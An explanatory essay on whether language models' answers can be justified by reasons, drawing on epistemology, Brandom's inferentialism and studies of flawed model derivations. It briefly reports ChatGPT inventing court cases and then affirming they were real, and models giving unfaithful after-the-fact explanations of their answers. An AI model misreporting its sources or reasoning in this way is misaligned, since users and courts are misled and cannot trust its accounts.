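# Can a language model's answers be justified by good reasons, and where does the justification lie?

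## What would it mean for a model's answer to be justified?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People ask ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which all run on such models, about subjects such as medicine, law, history and software. The answers often come with reasons, and users can ask for reasons when they don't. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief, assesses such reasons by asking whether they provide justification, meaning support that makes it right to accept a claim. Justification is separate from truth. A forecaster can have excellent grounds for predicting rain on a day that stays dry, and a gambler with no grounds sometimes picks the winner.

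Suppose a person who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks a language model whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The model answers that it is not, because both drugs raise the risk of bleeding. Four questions about this answer are easy to confuse.

The reason supports the answer. *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), tells patients on warfarin not to take ibuprofen unless a doctor has agreed to it, because it increases the chance of bleeding. *Adherence to Guidelines for Avoiding Drug Interactions Associated with Warfarin*, a Swedish register study, explains that anti-inflammatory drugs like ibuprofen damage the lining of the stomach and gut, make the body more sensitive to warfarin, and can stop blood platelets from clumping. The review *Prevention of Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Patients Receiving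 Direct Oral Anticoagulants* cites a Danish cohort of 51,794 people on anticoagulants, in which those who also took an anti-inflammatory had roughly 2.2 times the rate of gastrointestinal bleeding. That figure covers the two classes of drug, not warfarin and ibuprofen specifically. The model's flat "no" is slightly stronger than the NHS advice, which leaves room for a doctor's decision.

A model could give the same answer and the same reason whether or not the reason produced the answer. Suppose a model says not to take a drug with warfarin because of the risk of bleeding. That risk may have led it to the answer. Or the model may have learned that the answer to questions of the form "can I take this with warfarin?" is mostly no, and then added the clause about bleeding because such clauses usually follow.

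What text taught the model this? It could have been an NHS page, a pharmacology textbook, a patients' forum or several thousand documents together.

Anyone can easily check this answer without knowing anything about the model. The FDA's *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label* warns that the chance of stomach bleeding is higher for people taking a blood-thinning drug.

### How a language model produces an answer

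A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes them through a long series of arithmetic operations that use billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, the model predicts each next token in an enormous collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Most developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on ratings of its own answers. The weights don't store documents as separate records, although models can reproduce some passages word for word. Anything a page about warfarin contributed is spread across the same weights that every other page adjusted.

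To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every token it could write next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. In the ibuprofen answer, the model therefore writes the clause about bleeding after "No", from a text that already contains "No". The risk of bleeding may still have influenced the computation that led to "No", but we can't tell from the order of the words whether it did.

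Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. Each token depends on the text before it, so this reasoning can affect the answer, unlike a reason the model adds afterwards.

Developers can also connect a model to a search engine. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and it means the system fetches documents when a question is asked and adds them to the model's input. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) compares several systems that supply sources. ALCE retrieves 100 passages, selects the most relevant and gives them to the model with an instruction to cite them. In RARR, the model answers first, and the system then searches for passages that agree with the answer. Both systems give the reader an answer with a source, but only in ALCE did the model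 have that passage in its input when it answered.

### Reasons, and believing for a reason

Philosophers distinguish normative reasons from motivating reasons. As Alvarez and Way explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), a normative reason counts in favour of something, whether or not it moves anyone, while a motivating reason is one a person in fact acts on. In their example, a finance minister taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in favour of it. If a corrupt minister introduces the tax because her husband owns a low-sugar drinks company, reducing obesity is still a good reason for the tax, but it isn't her reason for introducing it.

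They add a third kind, explanatory reasons, and illustrate it with Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she is unfaithful. Her infidelity is the consideration that moves him, but she is faithful, so it cannot favour anything. The fact that he believes she has betrayed him explains the killing. Explanatory reasons need not favour anything or figure in anyone's deliberation. An engineer might completely explain a model's answer of "No" by tracing every arithmetic operation that produced it, without mentioning anything that counts in favour of that answer.

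Alvarez and Way write mainly about actions, though they note that an account of favouring should arguably cover beliefs too. In their terms, the bleeding risk in the ibuprofen case is a normative reason for the answer, and the model's motivating reason would be whatever consideration it actually based the answer on. The term "motivating reason" fits a program only loosely. On an influential view that they discuss, acting for a reason means taking it to count in favour of the action, and it is far from obvious that a language model does this.

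A person can have a good reason for a belief without holding the belief for that reason. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, Clayton Littlejohn imagines Alice, who has evidence that house prices will rise but has not worked through it or drawn any conclusion. She has a justification for the belief, but to believe it justifiably she would have to form the belief and base it on the right things. Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it the basing relation, and they most often analyse it as a kind of causation.

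*The Epistemic Basing Relation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a hard case devised by Keith Lehrer. A superstitious lawyer believes that his client is innocent of a murder because the cards say so. He then finds a complicated argument that proves the client's innocence, and he sees that it does. But the crime is so horrible, and he wants so much to see it solved, that the argument alone could never have convinced him. He still believes in the client's innocence only because of his faith in the cards. Lehrer thought that the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman thought that if the belief depends on the cards alone, the lawyer neither knows that his client is innocent nor is justified in believing it. Most people would probably agree with Goldman. On his view, a model trained on every relevant pharmacology paper gains no justification from them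 if its answer rests on something else.

### Inside, outside and defeat

Philosophers disagree about how much of a belief's support the believer must be able to see. Internalists hold that justification depends wholly on what is internal to the thinker, which usually means what the thinker can reach by reflection. On this view, two people who are alike internally have justification for the same beliefs. Externalists hold that facts outside the thinker's view can also matter, such as whether the process that produced the belief usually yields truths, as the version called reliabilism holds.

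Laurence BonJour's best-known objection to externalism concerns Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. One day Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York, and he is right. BonJour judges this belief unjustified. Amia Srinivasan replies with the case of Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent who leaves a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist, though she cannot point to anything he did. She is right, and had unconsciously picked up on subtle cues. Srinivasan holds that Nour knows her host is racist and that her belief is justified. A language model that has a good record but can't give a usable account of how it reaches its answers resembles both Norman and Nour in some ways, which is one reason to expect people to disagree about whether its answers are justified.

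Epistemologists call something "internal" if a person can discover it by reflection, so even the state of a person's own nerves counts as external. By that standard a model's weights are external too, unless the model has some way of reporting on them. The user's justification is also separate from the model's. The NHS page supports the patient with the headache in accepting the answer "no", even if the model reached it by habit.

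A reason can also have a defeater, which is information that removes the support the reason would otherwise give. *Epistemic Defeaters* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) gives the example of a bowl marked "sugar". The label justifies the belief that the bowl contains sugar, until the contents make coffee taste of salt. *Defeaters in Epistemology* (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy) gives a different case, in which a widget looks blue under a blue light. Learning about the light stops the widget's appearance from counting as evidence of its colour, though it gives no reason to think that the widget is some other colour.

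*Pollock’s undercutters and rebutters*, a teaching slide, defines the two kinds of defeater that John Pollock named. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the connection between the original reason and the conclusion. If a doctor who knows the patient says that a short course of ibuprofen is fine, that rebuts the model's answer. If the patient discovers that the model answers "no, risk of bleeding" to every question about combining warfarin with another substance, that undercuts it. The answer may still be correct, but the fact that the model gave it is no longer much reason to think so.

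### Right by luck

For a long time many philosophers took knowledge to be justified true belief. Gettier (1963) showed in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* that a justified true belief is not always knowledge. He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that the justification for a belief carries over to whatever the person correctly deduces from it.

Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he is unaware of it. His conclusion is true and he has good grounds for it, yet he does not know it, since he based it on Jones's coins and it is true because of his own.

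The ibuprofen answer could be a similar case. Warfarin works by blocking vitamin K, and ibuprofen does not. Suppose a normally dependable handbook lists ibuprofen as a vitamin K blocker too because of a misprint, and a retrieval system places the page in the model's input. The model generates the answer that the two drugs should not be combined because they act in the same way. A user who trusts the handbook has a justification for believing that the drugs should not be combined, and the belief is true, but the misprint could just as easily have led to a false one.

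Goldman's fake barn case shows that a justified belief can be true by luck even when it rests on no false premise. Henry drives through a town full of papier-mâché barn fronts and happens to look at one of the few real barns. His eyesight justifies his belief that it is a barn, but he would have been wrong if he had looked at one of the fakes. Defeasibility theorists say that the presence of so many fakes defeats his knowledge but leaves his belief reasonable. A model that is right about warfarin and ibuprofen but wrong about most other pairs of drugs puts its users in Henry's position, and they cannot discover this by checking that one answer.

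### Five definitions of knowledge, applied to models

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and worked out what each would require of a language model. They say a model believes a claim when it gives the claim high confidence compared with the alternatives. They also asked philosophers and computer scientists to rate the definitions from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). In the table, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5, and "disagreed" means a rating of 1 or 2.

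| Knowledge is... | What a model must do to know a claim | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| true belief | believe the truth, believe all that follows from it, and believe nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| justified true belief | believe the truth and be "partially interpretable" | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| a basic state that nothing simpler defines | have the claim in its "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
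| belief from intellectual virtue | believe the truth, from a cause that aims only at truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| belief that yields correct predictions | probably believe the truth, along with its relevant consequences | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

They credit the second definition to Robert Nozick. This is odd, because Littlejohn lists Nozick among those who think knowledge tracks the truth, and the modern philosophers Gettier criticized were Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer.

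Whether a model knows something can depend on the definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. Those two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so on the first definition the model does not know that they are. On the predictive definition it does, because "mammals do not lay eggs" holds in nearly every case. It also qualifies as a justified believer, because when asked to explain step by step, it listed the features of mammals, matched them to the platypus and treated egg-laying as an exception.

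The standard for that last verdict was easy to meet. "Partially interpretable" here means that the model can supply a rationale, possibly by ad hoc methods, and the test was whether the steps in the rationale were correct. Correct steps show that the reasons support the claim, but not that the model's confidence rested on them, so Lehrer's lawyer would pass this test too. The model had also given the same "yes" to the bare question, without any steps.

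The survey was small. The abstract mentions 100 philosophers and computer scientists, but the paper reports 105 respondents, about a tenth of whom were neither. That leaves about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts. Each computer scientist therefore accounts for nearly three percentage points of that group's results, but the gaps between the professions are much larger than that. Asked whether language models have knowledge now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, compared with 31% and 34% of the computer scientists. Asked whether such models could have knowledge in theory, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said yes.

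What could serve as a model's justification? Fierro and colleagues list four candidates:

- training-data attribution, which traces an answer back to the documents that taught it;
- a chain of thought that derives the answer;
- citations to sources;
- the probability that a calibrated model gives to its answer, calibrated meaning that about nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right.

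They write that "the jury is still out" on which of these are valid, or better than the others. They add that all four seem to require some insight into the model, which is true of tracing an answer to its training data but doubtful for citations, since anyone can open a cited page and read it. The four also serve different purposes. A citation lets a reader check the claim about ibuprofen, and a calibrated probability shows how often answers given with that much confidence turn out right. Neither shows whether the risk of bleeding had anything to do with the model's "no".

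### Two meanings of attribution

The word "attribution" is used for both citation and training-data attribution, and Worledge and colleagues distinguish the two meanings. Corroborative attribution finds a source that supports an output. The source may contain the same words, paraphrase them or logically entail them, and it need not have been in the training data. Contributive attribution finds the training documents that affected the output. It is defined by comparing the trained model with a second model trained on the same data minus one document.

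Their running example is the diameter of the moon, which a model gives as 3,475 kilometres. Any reliable astronomy page with that figure corroborates the answer, whichever model gave it. To find out whether a training document contributed to the answer, one can ask how the answer would change if the model were retrained without that document. If the retrained model replied "at least 3,000 kilometres", the document contributed, because the original figure no longer follows from the reply. If it replied "3,475,000 metres", the document did not contribute, because only the wording changed. Existing methods mostly measure the change in the model's prediction error on the original answer, which is a cruder test and sometimes flags documents unrelated to the question.

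The NHS page corroborates the ibuprofen answer whether or not the model trained on it. A forum post by somebody who felt ill one night after taking both drugs might have contributed to the answer and yet be poor evidence for it. If the answer had been wrong, a corroborative search could have exposed the error but would have done little to help the developers find its source. The contributive comparison has a problem with well-known facts. So many pages warn against taking ibuprofen with warfarin that the model would probably still answer no without any one of them, and a test that removes one document at a time could then find that none of them contributed.

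## Can a language model give reasons at all, or only text that looks like reasons?

Some philosophers would object to asking whether a model's reasons are good. They think that others must be able to hold a speaker to what she says for her to give a reason, and that nobody can hold a language model to anything. On this view, the clause "because both drugs raise the risk of bleeding" has the form of a reason and may be useful to the reader, but the model did not give a reason by producing it.

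### The space of reasons

The argument goes back to the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he held that when we say a person knows something, we are treating her as able to justify what she says, not describing what is happening inside her. He called this placing her in the logical space of reasons. A thermometer reads 30 degrees because heat has expanded the liquid in it. A person's statement that it is 30 degrees also has causes, but we can ask her how she knows, and her answer can be good or bad.

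*Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022) traces the idea of "giving and asking for reasons" to Sellars and credits Robert Brandom with expanding it. One of Brandom's examples is a parrot that says "that's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a person, but it doesn't treat "that's red" as following from "that's scarlet" or as ruling out "that's green". Brandom holds that the meaning of a claim consists in connections like these, a view called inferentialism.

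On Brandom's account, a speaker who asserts something is committed to the claim and to whatever follows from it, and must defend it if someone challenges it. Entitlement is the right to make the claim. A speaker can gain it by having good reasons or by relying on someone else who has them, and in everyday talk people grant it to each other until someone challenges the claim. Everyone in a conversation keeps a running record, which Brandom calls a score, of what the others are committed and entitled to.

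Suppose a pharmacist tells a customer on warfarin that a box of cold tablets is safe for him. He can tell his wife that the tablets are safe, and if she asks how he knows, he can refer her to the pharmacist. He asks the pharmacist why they are safe, and she says that the only painkiller in them is paracetamol. Then he finds ibuprofen on the list of ingredients. Nobody can be entitled both to what the label says and to what the pharmacist said. She checks the box, admits she was wrong and tells him not to take the tablets. That ends her commitment to the claim that they are safe and his entitlement to it, so he ought to correct what he told his wife. If the pharmacist recommends the same tablets to another customer on warfarin the next day, anyone who heard the first conversation can fault her for it.

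A chatbot could say everything the pharmacist said, including the admission. But the customer's correction does not change the model's weights, so the chatbot may well call the same tablets safe when someone else asks.

In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) tried a similar test on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Muhammad took the model's short answer on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and treated its claims as commitments. Muhammad then pushed the model towards morally loaded terms and stipulated a finding that clashed with one of its optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could discuss revising its view, but it "does not cleanly own withdrawals". The test covered one answer from one model, and people often withdraw claims untidily too.

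### Three arguments that models only imitate reasons

Sambrotta's *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”* (2026) defends and extends an article that used Brandom's account to deny that language models understand language. The argument depends on the difference between following a rule and merely conforming to one. A planet's orbit conforms to Kepler's laws, but the planet can't make a mistake about them. A child learning to talk can make mistakes, and the people around her treat what she says as right or wrong and expect her to answer for it. Developers also correct models during training, but Sambrotta thinks this only teaches the models which words tend to follow which. He concludes that the models' outputs simulate assertions.

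He considers some more generous descriptions. He objects to comparing a chatbot to a spokesman, who asserts things on someone else's behalf, because there is usually no identifiable person it speaks for. He also objects to comparing it to a small child, who can half assert things, because he thinks a child partly grasps the norms of inference, while a model responds to norms of another kind. He is friendlier to the idea that users make believe a responsible person wrote the text. He calls the outputs "degenerate speech acts".

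Sambrotta's claim that models respond only to word statistics is open to an objection from Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. They describe a "redescription fallacy", the inference that because developers trained a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. This confuses a system's training objective with a full description of the system, and it ignores later training for other purposes. Sambrotta's other claim, that nobody can hold a model to account, doesn't depend on how models work inside and is much harder to answer.

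Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a model generates an explanation of its answer the same way it generated the answer, by predicting one token after another. It doesn't inspect the weights, training data or internal states that produced the answer. Sarkar calls such an explanation an "exoplanation", because it comes from outside the process it appears to describe. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single request may improve the answer, but he says the explanation still doesn't report how the model produced the answer.

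He says that a model's explanation cannot reflect facts about its own processing if the model has no access to them. But models probably do have some access. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the internal states computed for earlier tokens feed into the processing of later ones, so traces of how the model handled the question are available while it writes the explanation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) also cites research suggesting that models have internal features that represent their confidence in an answer. Experiments can test whether models use such information to explain themselves accurately, and many have found that the explanations are unfaithful.

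Even if Sarkar is right about what produced the answer, the stated consideration may still support it. He accepts that exoplanations can help users justify and evaluate an output. When a model writes a spreadsheet formula, for example, the user mostly needs to know what the formula does, not how the model came up with it. He also points out that people rarely explain what they do by describing their neurons.

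Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues from the mathematics of prediction. For any text x, a model gives a probability distribution over what comes next, which he writes as κ(·|x). He then sets out what logical behaviour would require of it:

- If someone rewords x without changing its logic, the distribution should change by no more than a small amount ε.
- If y follows from x by a rule of logic, κ(y|x) should be at least 1 − δ, where δ is also small.

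Both numbers would be zero if the model were perfectly logically consistent. Training rewards a model for matching its data, which does not guarantee that either number will be small. Højer concludes that what looks like reasoning is regularity the model picked up from the data.

His argument relies on describing a model as a Markov process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. But every computer with finite memory fits that description, including one running a flawless theorem prover, so the description can't rule out reasoning. The two numbers would show how far we can rely on a model's arguments in general, though a particular argument can be valid whatever they are.

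### Can inferentialism include models?

Some philosophers use Brandom's theory in the models' favour. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, propose it as an account of what gives a model's words their meaning. Some theories of meaning start from what a speaker intends, so we would have to find out whether a model has intentions before applying them to it. Brandom's theory starts from public norms about which claims follow from which, so Arai and Tsugawa can stay neutral about whether a model has a mind.

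They also see a normative side in the way developers train models on human ratings. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. For each comparison, training tries to reduce the quantity

−ln σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)),

where r is the score, x is the prompt, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, this comes to about 0.13. If it scores two points lower, it comes to about 2.13. The developers then adjust the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from where it started. Arai and Tsugawa draw on this kind of training to develop a consensus theory of truth for models.

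This is the weakest part of the proposal. Nothing in the formula represents whether an answer is true, so if raters prefer a confident mistake, training rewards the mistake. Brandom himself denies that a community's agreement settles what is correct. The players in his game also keep score on each other, but the model does not hold its raters to any commitments. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), models generate candidate moves in the game and humans determine each move's standing. If that is right, inferentialism can explain why a model's sentences mean something without implying that the model asserts them.

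### Coherence and belief

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask the narrower question of whether norms of coherence apply to models. One such norm forbids believing both a claim and its denial. A person who believes both violates the norm and is irrational, while a toaster is arational because the norm doesn't apply to it.

For Hofweber and colleagues, the answer depends on how developers trained the model. A belief is defective if it is false, but there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't. A pre-trained model has learned only to predict text, so its internal states serve their purpose if they help with that, whether or not they are true. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that these states are not beliefs. There is also no reason to demand coherence from such a model, because the text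 it learns to predict contradicts itself. Further training can reward truthfulness, which gives the internal states the added purpose of being true. Two contradictory states can't both be true, so the norm of coherence then applies. The small model whose outputs stated that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals don't lay eggs would therefore be irrational if its developers had tuned it for truthfulness, and arational otherwise.

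They also define how strongly a model believes a claim p. Ask it "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways of saying yes, which gives as(p). Do the same for all the ways of saying no, which gives ds(p). The strength of the model's belief, or its credence, is

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

If a model gives 60% to yes, 20% to no and 20% to evasive replies, its credence in p is 0.75.

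Credences in p and in not-p ought to add up to 1, and the argument for this applies to anything that aims at the truth. The Brier score adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth, so lower is better. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in both p and not-p. Its score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whichever of the two is true. With a credence of 0.5 in each, its score would be 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, again whichever is true. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that incoherent credences always have a coherent alternative that scores better whatever the facts are.

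The doubtful premise is that training gives a model the aim of truth. Raters can reward only what they believe to be true, and Hofweber and colleagues admit that this may not connect training closely enough to truth. Inconsistent answers are also hard to interpret, since a model might produce them by reasoning badly or by learning inconsistent text well. In related work, Hofweber and colleagues trained a model from scratch on partly synthetic text in which they controlled the amount of contradiction, and the model's probabilities were more incoherent when the text was. They take this mostly as a sign that rational norms have some effect, but a model that had only learned its data would probably give the same result.

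They don't think norms for changing beliefs over time apply to present models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model. The pharmacist had to change her mind when she read the label. A model could therefore satisfy every norm they defend and still fall short of what Brandom expects of a speaker.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what researchers would have to find inside a model before they called it a belief. They reject the argument that a system trained to predict text cannot also track the truth. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and we track the truth in some areas anyway. They propose four criteria, which an internal representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

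- accuracy, meaning that it is mostly right where the model should have true beliefs;
- coherence, meaning that it respects logic and stays the same when someone rewords a sentence;
- uniformity, meaning that it works the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers;
- use, meaning that the model relies on it in working out what to write.

The evidence they review is not encouraging. Researchers look for beliefs with probes, which are small programs that use a model's internal state to classify the sentence it is processing as true or false. One set of probes was right more than 80% of the time on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about as accurate as guessing. The probes had probably picked up something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences. Other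 researchers found that models seem to represent truth differently in positive and negative statements about cities, which is weak evidence against uniformity.

To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers can alter it and see whether the model's answers get worse. If altering the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" made a model recommend a newspaper in the rain, that would suggest the model relied on that representation.

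Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable rather than accurate, but decided against it, partly because reasonableness is much harder to test. A representation could therefore meet all of their four criteria even if the model had no good reason for the belief.

Beckmann and Queloz are more optimistic about what models contain. They distinguish understanding of concepts, of facts, and of the principles that connect facts. Their main example of a concept is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in answer to unrelated questions, including one about the most calorific food at McDonald's. They also discuss a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could still read the position of the pieces from its internal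 state, and when they changed that state, its moves fitted the changed position. Beckmann and Queloz see a sign that networks can learn principles in cases where a network that has memorised its examples suddenly starts to do well on new ones, just as its internal complexity falls.

Researchers still dispute some methods for finding such features, and the Othello model is not a chatbot. Beckmann and Queloz think models understand things in a radically different way from humans. Still, their examples count against the view that models learn only surface patterns of words. They don't show that a model has the standing Sambrotta has in mind, since a system can keep track of a board without owing anyone an explanation of its moves.

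### The unsigned notebook

Suppose Sambrotta is right and no model is answerable for its reasons. It doesn't follow that nobody can assess them.

If you found an unsigned notebook, one page might have a proof that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. Any two odd numbers can be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, which add up to 2(a + b + 1). The writer may have copied this without understanding it, or may not have believed it, but you can still check each step and see that the proof works. If the next page has a supposed proof that 1 equals 2, you can look for the line that divides by zero. The first proof is good and the second is bad, even though the writer isn't there to be challenged or to withdraw a claim.

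Topos Institute's *Taking nonlogical concepts seriously* (2024) uses "X, Y ⊢ Z" to mean that X and Y together are a good reason for Z, in other words, that it is incoherent to accept both and reject Z. The definition mentions premises and a conclusion but no speaker. The piece is an exposition of a book by Brandom and Ulf Hlobil.

A sceptic could reply that whoever wrote the notebook meant something by it. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that sentences get their meaning from speakers' intentions, and that a chatbot's outputs therefore have no meaning. Even if that is true, a reader can interpret the output as ordinary English and judge whether the argument is good. Another reply is that inferences are good or bad only by standards that speakers maintain, where speakers are people who can be held to account for what they say. That may also be true, but readers are such speakers,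 and they can apply their standards to a text regardless of what produced it.

Unlike the ibuprofen answer, the proof in the notebook contains nearly everything you need to check it. "Both drugs raise the risk of bleeding" depends on facts about blood and stomach linings that nobody can check by reading the sentence. A customer who hears it from a pharmacist can rely on the pharmacist's entitlement to say it. If Sambrotta is right, a model has no such entitlement, so the customer needs other support, such as the NHS page or perhaps the model's record of being right. The lack of anyone who answers for a reason matters more when we have to take more of that reason on trust.

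### Who answers for the answer?

Sarkar discusses the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing nonexistent court cases generated by ChatGPT. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, and got the answer that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases. Anyone could have checked this by searching the databases. The court sanctioned the lawyers after the fabrication was discovered. In Brandom's terms, they had committed themselves to the citations by filing the brief, and they could not refer the judge to ChatGPT the way the customer referred his wife to the pharmacist.

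*Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses Brandom's account to explain why claims stronger than their evidence do harm. If a model writes that a treatment works when the only evidence is one small trial, readers may treat this as settled and draw further conclusions from it, and nobody will hold the model accountable for those conclusions. An expert who did this repeatedly would lose her colleagues' trust. Poibeau's *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* also argues for more attention to accountability, since a model can refer to the right thing and still say something false about it.

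If a model can't take responsibility for an answer, people have to decide who will. A reader who repeats the answer becomes responsible for defending it, and often can't do so without checking it first. A company can also take responsibility in advance. A pharmacy, for example, could agree to take the same responsibility for its website's chatbot's answers as it does for its pharmacists'. The chatbot still wouldn't be asserting anything, but a customer who was told that a medicine contained no ibuprofen and then found it on the label could complain to the pharmacy, which would have a reason to correct the answer for everyone else.

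## How can a stated reason be judged good or bad on its content?

Suppose someone asks a model whether 97 is prime, meaning that the only whole numbers that divide it are 1 and 97. The model says yes, because 97 is odd, doesn't end in 0 or 5, and has digits that add up to 16, which isn't a multiple of 3. The answer is right, but the reason isn't good enough. We can find this out without knowing anything about the author, as with the proofs in the unsigned notebook.

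### Four tests

We can first check whether the premises are true. In this example they are, because 97 is odd, it ends in 7, and 9 + 7 = 16.

The premises must also be relevant to the conclusion. These are, because they rule out 2, 3 and 5 as divisors. If the model had added that 97 is the number of a local bus, that might also have been true, but it would not have supported the conclusion.

The premises together have to be enough to establish the conclusion, and in this argument they aren't. Everything the argument uses about 97 is also true of 91, except that the digits of 91 add up to 10, which isn't a multiple of 3 either. But 91 is 7 × 13, so it isn't prime. The argument needs only one more premise, that 97 isn't divisible by 7, because if 97 were the product of two smaller numbers, one of them would be less than 10, and every number from 2 to 9 is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

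Finally, the argument must not leave a known defeater unanswered. Anyone who knows that 91 is 7 × 13 has an undercutting defeater for the model's original argument, because the same checks would give a false answer for 91.

The completed argument guarantees its conclusion, but most everyday reasons don't. If a clinic's website lists Monday hours, that is normally a good reason to go there on Monday. But if the user has mentioned that this Monday is a public holiday, a model that relies on the usual hours has given a bad reason, even if the clinic turns out to be open. How much support a reason must provide also depends on the stakes. A half-remembered rule about drug interactions may justify looking the drugs up but not taking them.

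Recent models have failed each of these tests. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected solutions to hard physics problems from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One problem asked how many values in a series lie below 14. The model wrongly assumed that two of the values were exactly equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was still correct. Another problem asked whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model said the mute lowers it because the amplitude decreases, which is irrelevant. The frequency does go down, but because the mute adds mass.

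*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes an insufficient argument by Gemini. The model built an elaborate proof that required certain paths not to cross, but it never checked that they don't. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) gives a legal example of an ignored defeater. GPT-5.4 had to assess whether a restriction on a prisoner's mail was lawful. It gave weight to a Turkish court's finding that the restriction was unlawful, although Turkey's Constitutional Court had overturned that finding.

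### Right answers with bad derivations

Researchers usually score models on their final answers, because a program can check them against an answer key. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, but only 60 of its derivations are sound. A sound derivation leads to a right answer, so 20 of the 80 right answers, or a quarter, lack a good reason.

Long derivations are especially likely to contain an error. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being sound, and the steps are independent, the chance that all ten are sound is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99% per step, it is about 90%. Real steps are not independent, because a wrong intermediate result can make the later steps wrong too. *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), a test built from university course problems, found that a strong model could usually carry out a single step when given the right sub-question, but had more trouble deriving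 correct intermediate results and keeping them correct throughout the solution. Giving models the intermediate answers helped more than giving them only the sub-questions.

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, measured how often models reached right answers through incorrect proofs. They collected 5,062 proofs by six models, and 13 judges marked each one correct or incorrect. All the judges had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or come close to qualifying. For 112 competition problems with a definite final answer, the researchers kept only solutions that got the answer right. Requiring a correct proof as well reduced final-answer accuracy by 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by almost 30% for OpenAI's o3. Developers have since replaced both models.

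The newer models in the physics study did better. They produced 237 solutions to 79 problems, and 154 had the right answer. Of those 154, 24 contained a false step. Yeadon and colleagues looked at what each of these steps contributed:

- eight were in an exploratory passage, or the model corrected them before reaching its conclusion;
- seven were side remarks;
- seven were errors in calculation or algebra that didn't affect the answer;
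- two, the ones about the series of values and the violin, left the answer without a valid argument.

So about one right answer in six contained a false step, but only about one in 77 depended on a bad argument, far lower than the quarter in the invented example. However, Yeadon and colleagues didn't count a plausible but unsupported claim, or an omitted proof, as an error. They could therefore have found no error in a derivation like the original argument about 97, in which every statement is true but one check is missing. The judges in the Open Proof Corpus had rules about how much a proof could leave out, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

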